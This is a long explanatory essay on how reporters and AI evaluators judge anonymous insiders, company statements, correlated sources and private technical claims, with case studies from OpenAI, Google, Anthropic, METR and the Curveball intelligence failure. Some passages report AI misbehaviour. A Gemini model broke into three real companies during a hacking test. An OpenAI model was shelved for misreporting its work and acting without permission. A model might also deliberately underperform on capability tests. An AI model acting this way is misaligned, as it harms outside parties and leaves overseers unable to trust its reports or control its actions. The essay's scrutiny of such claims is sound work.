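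The reporter can ask whether the source ran the test, read the results, attended the meeting or heard about it from a colleague. Asking for the date and the model version also helps, because developers test many versions and release few. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. AIWI records the article's sources as eight people familiar with the testing, one of whom had tested OpenAI's o3 model. A tester knows how much time they were given, but not necessarily what other groups were testing in the meantime.

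Reporters also differ on how much to trust people with direct knowledge. Sun told The Objective that she takes the predictions of founders and engineers as sincere, although sincerity doesn't make them right. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who also works in public relations, replied that the companies have an incentive to mislead reporters. Reporters need to check the claims on either view, because a sincere engineer can be badly wrong about AI, as the programmers in METR's trial were about their own speed, and a company with something to sell may still be telling the truth. Zitron sensibly becomes more sceptical the more he wants something to be true.

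### Obtaining documents: OpenAI's exit agreements

A document is most valuable when the claim is about what the document contains. On May 17, 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*; Piper, 2024). She wrote that it forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity (the shares or similar rights they had already earned), which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

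OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day. According to Getahun, he said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it. His reply confirmed the main point of the story, since Piper had reported only that the company could take the equity.

Vox then obtained more documents. Gizmodo reports that Altman and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apparently signed some of the papers containing the clawback terms. Some employees had only a week to decide. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it makes his ignorance of it harder to believe, or at least to excuse.

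OpenAI then changed its terms. In a memo seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units, never would, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to remove such terms from its standard departure papers. The main evidence that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is its own statement, but a former employee who had lost a large amount would have had good reason to say so once the company lifted the ban.

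Documents can also mislead, because a file may be a forgery, an early draft, or a rule that nobody follows. For a contract, reporters can resolve most of these doubts by comparing copies from several people who left the company at different times. Documents are weaker evidence for technical claims. A slide showing that a model scored 90% on a hacking test may be authentic, but it doesn't establish that the test was good or that the model had no help.

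### Finding a second source: Reuters and Q*

Newsrooms usually want at least one more source for an anonymous claim. The second source should answer an open question before hearing what the first one said, for the same reason that METR wanted to interview Anthropic staff who had not read the company's checklist answers. Someone asked "Is it true that the model deceived its testers?" may agree out of politeness, or because they have heard the same rumour.

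Reuters had two sources for a report it published in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back. The text in RNZ's *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) shows that different parts of the story had different support:

- Two people said that several researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that could threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of several reasons for the firing.
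- One of the two said that a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") had solved mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils, which made researchers very optimistic.
- Reuters had not seen the letter, its writers did not reply, and Reuters could not verify what Q* could do.

Even OpenAI's apparent confirmation came through one of the same people, who said the company had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to certain media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery*, a source contradicted the report, telling The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

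Later evidence supports one part of the report and counts against another. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and that September OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and is much better at mathematics. The researchers' optimism was therefore reasonable. But in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to Altman's firing. The review is not fully independent, because OpenAI's board commissioned it, but it is better evidence of the board's reasons than the accounts of two anonymous people who may not have been on the board. Nobody appears to have published the letter.

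Reuters disclosed what it could not check. Even if its two sources were right about the letter, they told readers almost nothing about the danger, because they did not specify the letter's safety concerns. A reporter in that position can ask what problems the system solved, how many it got wrong, and whether those problems were in its training data. An outside mathematician or computer scientist could then at least judge whether the results, if accurately reported, would be surprising.

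### Asking the company: Gemini and GPT-6.1 Astra

When reporters ask a company for comment, it may correct a mistake or even confirm the story. But asking also warns the company, which can then start looking for the source or publish its own version first. If a question includes a detail that only three people know, the company may quickly work out which of them is the source.

Companies can also answer a slightly different question, as Altman did when he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, so a reporter should compare the exact wording of a denial with the claim. Other companies attack the report. In an old column for The Information, Lessin wrote that technology companies were publicly disputing unflattering stories more often than at any time in her career, and that misleading pushback was bad for everyone.

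On September 18, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini had broken into the systems of three companies in May while Irregular, an outside firm, was testing the model's hacking skills. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* gives the details that Google confirmed the same day. The test involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one, and in one case the model guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it found login details in public repositories.

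Google also explained why it had not disclosed the break-ins. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, it saw no need to because they had done no harm, and it did not regard them as misalignment because Gemini had stopped once it identified the systems as real. In The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), Irregular says that it notified all the affected developers in late July, so Google seems to have known for about seven weeks before the Journal's report.

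The confirmation establishes that the break-ins happened, but reporters have only Google's account of why the model stopped and whether it did any damage. Google did not name the model or the three companies, so reporters could not ask the victims. A log of the model's actions would show when it stopped and what it wrote just before.

A reporter could have asked Google about this without a leak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents linked to Irregular, so the obvious next question was which other developers the firm had worked for. It is not publicly clear how the Journal learned of the break-ins.

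Ten days later, the Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by failing to disclose accurately what it had and had not done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* shows that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke to the Journal by name that Monday. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision to other media after the Journal's story appeared.

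OpenAI therefore took part in the report, and readers knew it. Jain's statement in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* is milder than the Journal's account. Jain mentioned how the model "communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done" and added that it was better than its predecessors at avoiding laziness. The two descriptions may refer to the same behaviour. To judge how bad it was, a reporter would need to know how often the model misreported its work, on which tasks, and how often the previous model had done so.

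### Telling readers who the source is

Editors want readers to be able to judge an unnamed source. The Washington Post tells its reporters, in rules reproduced by Accountable Journalism, to avoid "sources" and "informed sources" and to indicate the person's position and point of view. "Two employees who ran the tests" is far more useful than "people familiar with the matter", which could describe a chief scientist or someone who overheard a conversation. But if only five people ran the tests, the more specific description may give the sources away. If sixty people have seen the results, "an employee who has seen the results" is safer and still shows that the source is not repeating gossip.

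Sometimes the anonymous insider speaks for the company. In the column on reporting about private companies, Lessin complained of stories whose unnamed sources were company representatives trying to plant news "without fingerprints". A developer might use such a source to let investors know about a powerful new model, or to give its version of a dismissal without having to defend it. Readers then mistake the company for two separate sources, an insider and a spokesperson who declines to comment.

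Reporters can ask a source whether the press office knows about the conversation. They should be more suspicious that the company arranged it if the source offers nothing unflattering, uses phrases that later turn up in the official statement, or calls several news organizations on the same day. If the company did arrange the interview, the reporter can ask it to put the information on the record. If it refuses and the news is still worth printing, the article should describe the source as someone the company authorized to speak.

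Caveats can also disappear when other outlets repeat a story. The headline on Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) ended with "sources say". RNZ, the New Zealand broadcaster, ran the same text under a headline that presented the breakthrough and the board's knowledge of it as facts. RTDNA advises newsrooms that repeat another outlet's anonymous report to credit the outlet and describe its sources as clearly as they can.

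### Comparing the four reports

| Report | Basis | Well established | Still mainly on someone's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox, May 2024: OpenAI could take equity from leavers who criticized it | The agreement itself | The terms existed | OpenAI never used them; Altman did not know of them |
| Reuters, November 2023: staff warned the board about Q* | Two anonymous people | The project existed | The letter, its contents and its effect on the board |
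| The Wall Street Journal, September 2026: Gemini broke into three companies | The Journal's reporting, then Google's confirmation | The break-ins happened | They did no harm, and the model stopped by itself |
| The Wall Street Journal, September 2026: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The Journal's reporting and a named OpenAI official | OpenAI cancelled the release for safety reasons it described | How often the model deceived users |

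The reports were most reliable about contracts, decisions and events, and least reliable about how capable or dangerous a model was. Company confirmation did little to strengthen the claims about capability and danger, because a developer that confirms an incident also chooses which facts to release. In the Gemini and Astra cases, the developer left out the facts that an outsider would need to estimate the risk.

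Readers cannot use four famous stories to calculate how often anonymous reports are right. The stories became famous partly because the companies responded. Nobody knows how many similar claims reporters dropped because they could not confirm them, or how many published claims were wrong but never disproved.

### How many insiders talk anonymously

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) tracked 30 anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as concerning AI safety. AIWI says these 30 outnumbered all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. It calls the 30 cases "selected" but does not explain how it selected them. The count is therefore a minimum for that year, and it doesn't establish how common anonymous disclosure is or reliably indicate how fast it is growing.

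The group describes sixteen cases in detail. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. None is about Google, which may mean that its staff talk less, that reporters have fewer contacts there, or that the group chose other cases. Some cases, such as the slow progress of OpenAI's Stargate data centres, have little to do with dangerous models. The insiders also include federal employees, a former Pentagon contracting official and the named leaders of nonprofits that OpenAI had subpoenaed.

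Each case counts once, whether it came from one person or more than 30. To find out how many employees of AI developers talk to the press, someone would have to count people instead, leave out officials and outsiders, and avoid counting an employee twice for talking to two newspapers. Reporters could not supply that information without endangering their sources.

### What the law protects in December 2026

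An employee who talks to a reporter may be bound by a confidentiality clause, which forbids revealing the company's secrets, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticizing the company, even with facts that everyone knows. OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, but it still enforces rules on sensitive information, which it cited when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. US trade secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but this immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

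California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects employees at companies that train the largest models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a broken safety promise can become a violation that staff may report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

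SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR, so a safety researcher who tells METR more than the employer has approved may have no protection under this law. Engineers whose jobs SB 53 doesn't cover have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports to the authorities or a manager about suspected breaches of law, but not about dangers that break no law.

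European rules come closer to protecting a reporter's source. The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since August 2, 2026. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work and report it internally or to an authority. It also protects them if they go public after an authority has failed to act in time, usually within three months. They may go public at once if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it, or that they would face retaliation for reporting it to one. Contracts cannot waive these rights. But the directive takes effect through national laws, which an employee in San Francisco would probably find hard to rely on.

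The United States still has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to the public. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting such a problem. The bill mainly covers reports to the government and the employer, so it would offer little protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

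In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending on November 5. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the midterm elections that week gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill, it will lapse when the new Congress meets, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

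## When all the sources belong to one circle

Better legal protection might persuade more insiders to talk, but more sources do not necessarily provide more evidence. Suppose ten engineers tell an evaluator that their company's monitor catches nearly all sabotage by AI agents. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them has tested the monitor separately, but if they all heard the claim at the same meeting from the person who built it, the evaluator has only that person's opinion.

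### How sources come to agree

The engineers all heard their claim at the same meeting. An evaluator can often find this out by asking each of them how they know, since few people mind saying they heard something at a meeting.

A shared outlook is harder to detect. People with the same training, friends and employers may each examine the evidence for themselves and still make the same mistake. The economists and machine learning experts who predicted the result of METR's 2025 trial agreed almost exactly, which could have happened without any copying, and were wrong by nearly 60 percentage points.

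In circular reporting, a claim looks like confirmation when it comes back to someone who has already heard it. An engineer tells a reporter that a model deceived its testers. The reporter asks an evaluator about it, and the evaluator mentions it to a friend at the company. When the reporter later calls the friend, the friend says an outside evaluator told him the same thing. The reporter seems to have three sources, but only the engineer has any evidence.

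### The effective number of sources

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of sources. Suppose that each source's error has a variance v (roughly, its average squared size), and that r is the average correlation between the errors of any two sources. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they always make the same mistake. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

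v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With k fully independent sources, the variance would be v/k. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) sets the two equal to get

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Average correlation between errors (r) | 3 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
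| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

However many people the evaluator asks, their answers are worth at most 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same limit to panels of AI models that judge other models' work, so an evaluator can't escape it by replacing people with models that make similar mistakes. Clemen and Winkler had already shown in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that dependent sources are worth fewer independent ones, sometimes far fewer.

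Ignoring the correlation between experts' judgements makes people overconfident. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives an example of an event that initially has a 50% chance. One fairly well calibrated expert puts it at 70% and another at 80%. If they had independent evidence, someone who combined their answers should be about 90% sure, because each expert would have reasons that the other lacked. With a correlation of 0.95, the combined figure is only 76%. Yet Wilson (2017) points out in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* that most mathematical methods for combining judgements assume independent experts.

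The formula applies to averages and can mislead an evaluator who takes a majority vote. Suppose that 11 employees each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. Half the time they all repeat the same briefing, and otherwise they answer independently, so r is 0.5. The majority will be right about 68% of the time. With 101 employees it will be right about 79% of the time, although the effective number rises only from 1.8 to 2.0. The improvement comes entirely from the times when they answer independently. No number of employees could get the majority above 80%, because half the time they all repeat a briefing that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

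### Judging the correlation

Evaluators rarely know how correlated their sources' errors are. Agreement alone does not reveal this, because people also agree when they are all right. If staff have answered seed questions, whose answers the evaluator can check, the evaluator can compare their mistakes and calculate how often two people erred in the same direction and by how much. Ten questions are too few for this, because a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 0.9.

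Another approach is to guess how much of the error everyone shares. If the shared part is typically b and the individual part typically σ, then

r = b² / (b² + σ²)

If employees' estimates have a shared error of 15 percentage points and an individual error of 20, the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Sixteen employees, the number in Anthropic's survey, would then provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and a hundred would provide as much as 2.7.

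Counting origins is often easier. Suppose five of ten sources heard a claim at one briefing and the other five heard it at a second, independent briefing. Of the 45 pairs of sources, 20 heard the same briefing, so the average correlation is 20/45 and the effective number of sources is 2. If nine heard one briefing and one heard the other, the effective number falls to 1.2, because a simple average gives nine tenths of the weight to one briefing. The evaluator can bring it back to 2 by weighting the two briefings equally.

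If none of this is possible, the evaluator can at least try several values of r. Estimates from colleagues on one team are not enough to support a conclusion that holds only when r is below 0.1.

### Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, part of an official inquiry, traces the error largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The service would not let Americans question him directly, but it passed his statements to a branch of the US Defense Department. That branch sent out almost 100 reports from him in less than two years and saw itself as a "conduit" with no duty to vet him.

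Three other people supplied one report each, and analysts treated these reports as corroboration. Intelligence officers judged one of the three to be a fabricator in the spring of 2002, but nobody withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again that July. The October assessment attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Another of the three retracted his story in 2003.

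Repetition made the evidence look broader than it was. The Commission found that a "daily drumbeat" of short reports to the president could seem like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. Several foreign services also judged Curveball's account reliable, but they were all assessing his story. When a foreign official told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, the chief at first thought it "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

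After the invasion, troops found two trailers, which the CIA presented in May 2003 as probable mobile weapons plants. Curveball looked at photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described. His story and the CIA's view of the trailers therefore seemed to confirm each other. American investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

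Evidence independent of his account exposed him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme began. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. Satellite images had shown by 2001 that a wall blocked the route he described for the trailers, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.

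Reporters covering Iraq relied on a similar circle of sources. The New York Times' *NYTimes explains its flawed Iraq reporting* (2004), a note from the paper's editors, describes how American officials "eagerly confirmed" the accounts of Iraqi exiles. Some of those officials had believed misinformation from the exiles. A reporter who checked an exile's story with one of these officials would have followed the usual rule of finding a second source but learned almost nothing.

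### Evaluators and the companies they need

Curveball lied, but honest people can produce the same false agreement. In AI, many of the people who judge developers also depend on them.

METR lists 15 evaluations of particular models on its website, from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 12 of them as partnerships with the companies. The other three covered DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She explained that developers give METR free use of models for evaluations, and that several also do so for its other research.

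METR had little independence in its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to publish its findings, so it later asked people not to describe the work as an audit. It also said that whether it expanded its work as an outside evaluator would depend partly on whether companies were keen for it to do so.

This kind of dependence can bias the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer can choose between two evaluators, one of whom is quicker to call a model dangerous. If the developer keeps choosing the milder one, most published assessments will be mild.

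There is some evidence against a strong effect at METR. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, five months after METR publicly criticized the company's staff survey. But in both its 2025 review and its survey review, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Nobody yet knows whether an evaluator would keep its access after telling the public that a developer's best model was too dangerous to release.

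When several evaluators depend on the same developer for access, their conclusions can also share a single source. METR and Redwood Research both investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither group could question the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data, and both left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agreement between the two groups is therefore a better check on their reasoning than on the data OpenAI gave them. In a comment on its 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

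Donations are a smaller concern. Barnes wrote that METR would accept money from individual employees of developers, except senior decision-makers, if these donations made up less than half of METR's funding. METR now tells donors that it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so the rule has apparently become stricter.

### People who change employers

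Developers and evaluators hire from the same small field. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni both worked for evaluators, Korbak at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, when they led *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning. Both later joined OpenAI and were among the researchers it fired in 2026.

Staff moves between evaluators and developers have advantages. A former evaluator knows what an outsider needs to see, and a former developer employee knows which logs exist and which colleagues to ask. But people who have worked together are likely to worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Evaluators may also hesitate to embarrass a company that might offer them a job. The appeal of such a job is probably growing, since Barnes describes the pay at AI companies as "skyrocketing" and says that METR's fundraising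 limits its recruitment.

Professional networks narrow a sample too. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, its own staff and contacts replied at a much higher rate than strangers. Employees who volunteer for interviews may also know and trust the person asking. Reporters usually find new sources through old ones. If one source suggests two colleagues, and each new person suggests two more, the reporter has 15 sources after three rounds, 14 of them reached through the first.

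### Philanthropists who pay for AI reporting

In late 2025, a reporter's own financial ties came into question. NBC News had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), a story on the news site Semafor, revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the NBC article's author. The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months. One of Tarbell's funders is the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and that appeared in the NBC story. NBC then added a disclosure to the article.

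Tarbell has supported reporting at outlets including Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tani describes Coefficient Giving as having ties to Anthropic. Critics believe newsrooms are accepting free labour from one side of a dispute.

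Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates Tarbell's funding from what its fellows write, and that it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of attacking independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said that the funder is not involved in coverage decisions. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, would not discuss the arrangements on the record, but emphasized that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. An executive at one outlet thought that OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy". OpenAI declined to comment.

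Tani credits the fellows with legitimate scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. Semafor had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

By Tani's account, OpenAI objected to the funding, not the reporting. The funding tie therefore gives readers little reason to doubt the facts in the NBC article. It matters more for which subjects and sources journalists choose. If fellows at five outlets learn about AI from the same teachers and call the same experts, their five articles may reflect one outlook, even if every editor is independent.

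### Newsrooms that depend on AI companies

AI companies also pay news organizations, probably far more than philanthropists do. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed in May 2024 to let OpenAI use its articles. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media signed with OpenAI the same month, and Time did in June. Both have hosted Tarbell fellows, so a reporter funded by AI critics could be working for a company that OpenAI was paying. Semafor launched a news feed in 2024 with sponsorship from Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor.

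These payments have not prevented damaging stories. Vox published its reports on OpenAI's exit agreements in the same month that its parent company signed the deal, and the Journal revealed in 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. As with Tarbell, the payments could still have subtler effects, such as an editor assigning fewer reporters to the company. The New York Times has the opposite interest, because since December 2023 it has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles.

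Reporters depend on companies for access as well as money. Before a launch, a developer may brief selected reporters who promise not to publish until a set time. A reporter who is no longer invited will publish hours after competitors, and may also lose interviews with executives. When the set time comes, ten articles appear at once with the same test results and quotations. A reader could easily take them for ten separate assessments, though they all rely on the same briefing.

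Reporters and companies also have little reason to tone down a claim that a model is astonishingly powerful, because the claim attracts readers to the news site and investors to the developer.

A researcher could test how much either kind of tie matters by comparing articles by Tarbell fellows with articles by colleagues in the same newsroom, and a publisher's coverage before and after it signed with OpenAI. The researcher could look at the experts quoted, the number of corrections, and how often an article reported a company's claim without an outside check. Tani cites no such comparison for either side.

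### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to trace each claim to its first observer. The evaluator asks each source how they know, then asks the person they name the same question, until someone says they ran the test themselves or no one can be traced further back. The evaluator can also record which statements support each conclusion, so that if a source retracts a statement, the evaluator can find every conclusion it affects. The WMD Commission found that the Defense Department branch had begun attaching warnings to a fabricator's old reports, but that the intelligence agencies still could not electronically track which sources a finished paper relied on.

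Tracing a claim to its source takes time, and each step gives another person a chance to guess who has been talking. Newspapers also can't reveal their anonymous sources' names to each other, so two of them may rely on the same person for a claim without knowing it.

A second remedy is to look for dissenters and people who do other jobs. The strongest internal doubts about Curveball came from officers who dealt with foreign services, while the CIA's weapons analysts mostly defended him. One of the doubting officers recalled a superior telling her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball. At an AI developer, a security engineer may know that an agent's permissions were wider than the research team believed, and a lawyer may have read an incident report that the engineers never saw.

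Adding one outsider can help an evaluator much more than adding more colleagues from the same circle. Ten colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent sources. Adding ten more from the same circle raises this only to 1.9. Adding one equally accurate outsider with unrelated errors instead raises it to 2.8, provided that the evaluator gives the outsider about a third of the total weight. An outsider with twice the error variance still raises it to 2.3, with a smaller weight. However, an evaluator who badly wants a dissenter may accept a poorly informed one. Dissenters can also form a circle of their own, for instance if former employees discuss a company in the same group chat.

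Reviewers without ties to the field can question assumptions that everybody inside it shares. An expert in aviation safety might ask why a company treats a lack of recorded incidents as reassuring. But such a reviewer would need weeks to learn the subject and might miss a technical mistake that a former OpenAI engineer would notice at once. Developers may also be reluctant to show secrets to another organization. As a compromise, experienced evaluators could gather the evidence, and an unconnected reviewer could examine whether it supports their conclusions.

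Disclosing ties is an easier remedy. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. NBC made its disclosure only after OpenAI complained, too late for people who had already read the article. Even a prompt disclosure leaves readers to guess how much the interest affected the result, and it gives a company an easy way to dismiss findings it can't refute. Some ties may also stay secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to known only to a small internal group, for information that includes funding and relationships with developers.

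A source audit can reveal patterns that no single disclosure would show. A newsroom goes through its last hundred AI stories and records who made each important claim, whom they work for, how they knew, and who introduced them to the reporter. For example, two people might have introduced 12 of its 20 most frequent sources, or every story about one company might have relied on that company's safety team. Evaluators could do the same with their interviews. The work is slow, and newsrooms may try to automate it, as discussed in *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* (Columbia Journalism Review, November 2025).

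An audit of anonymous sources creates a list of their names, which their employer would want and a court order or a hacker could expose. The newsroom can use code names and store the real names elsewhere, but then an outside auditor can't check whether two code names belong to the same person.

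## How private technical claims are checked against independent evidence

A newsroom that has audited its sources knows who told it what but may not know whether the claims are true. To check, reporters and evaluators look for evidence that neither the informant nor the developer can influence, as METR did when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

### A procedure for checking a claim

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that her company's unreleased model is "scarily good at finding security holes". No evidence could disprove this, because she has not said what would count as good. The reporter should ask questions until the claim is specific enough to disprove, such as "Given the source code of 20 widely used programs and no hints, the model found a serious, previously unknown flaw in at least five of them, in under a day each."

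The reporter then lists what else would probably have happened if the engineer's claim were true. The company would have told the five programs' maintainers, who would have released fixes. Some maintainers would also have credited the company or listed the flaws in a public database. Five reports from the same company within two weeks would be hard to explain if the engineer had made the story up. New fixes alone would be weak evidence, because maintainers fix flaws every week.

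Next, the reporter looks for evidence that the engineer does not control. The engineer could supply an internal slide listing the five flaws, but the person who wrote it may also be the one who told her about them. The maintainers have their own dated emails and no stake in the company's reputation. If none of them has heard from the company, the claim may be false, or the company may have found the flaws and not reported them. The reporter can ask the engineer which it is.

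Finally, the reporter lists what nobody has checked. The maintainers can confirm that the flaws exist, but not that the model found them without human help or that the company tried 20 programs rather than 2,000. An article can then report the five flaws as fact and attribute the rest to the engineer. The list is also useful after publication, because a reader may know one of the missing facts.

### Ordering evidence by independence

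Most evidence about AI models passes through the developer at some point, so it helps to ask what the developer could have influenced. The table lists evidence from least to most independent.

| Evidence | What the developer still controls | What an outsider can catch |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's summary | Which facts to include and how to word them | Contradictions with its other statements |
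| The developer's raw records, such as logs and transcripts | What it recorded and which records it hands over | Mistakes and omissions in the summary |
| Tests run by outsiders | Access to the model, and sometimes what the outsiders may publish | Results that the developer got wrong or chose selectively |
| Results anyone can repeat | How it describes the way it got the result | Mistakes by the developer and by the first outsiders to check |

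One announcement can include both claims that outsiders can check and claims that they can't yet check. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI said that its models had solved three famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. It published the model's output for two of them, so experts could start checking. The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Until then, other mathematicians have only OpenAI's summary.

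Evidence that is more independent of the developer is not always more useful. Anyone can check a published proof, but outsiders cannot repeat an incident that happened on a developer's servers, so raw records of it may be the best evidence available. An outsider's test may also accurately measure something other than what the reader wants to know.

### Anthropic's estimate of effective compute

The number that METR could not check in its 2025 review was Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" the company had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with some fixed set of methods. A developer can increase it by using more chips for longer or by finding better training methods:

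effective compute = physical computation × efficiency gain from better methods

If a developer uses four times as much computation and its methods are 2.5 times as efficient, effective compute grows tenfold. If the efficiency gain is really fivefold, effective compute grows twentyfold.

An outsider could check the amount of physical computation against chip-hours, electricity use or invoices from the company that rented out the chips. To check the efficiency gain, an outsider would have to train small models with the old and new methods, compare how much computation each method needs to reach the same score, and assume that the ratio also holds for large models. This test would require access to the developer's secret methods as well as its chips.

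Anthropic at first gave METR little information about its method. It later explained how it had estimated the efficiency gains and gave details on whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from early in its reinforcement learning. METR could use that comparison to find inconsistencies in Anthropic's figures, but not to detect a consistent measurement error, because all the figures came from Anthropic.

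The estimate of effective compute mattered because it helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR also had its own evidence, from measuring how long a software task Opus 4 could complete. A model might deliberately do badly on such tests, but it can't change how many chips its developer used to train it, so a trustworthy compute estimate would be a check on the test scores.

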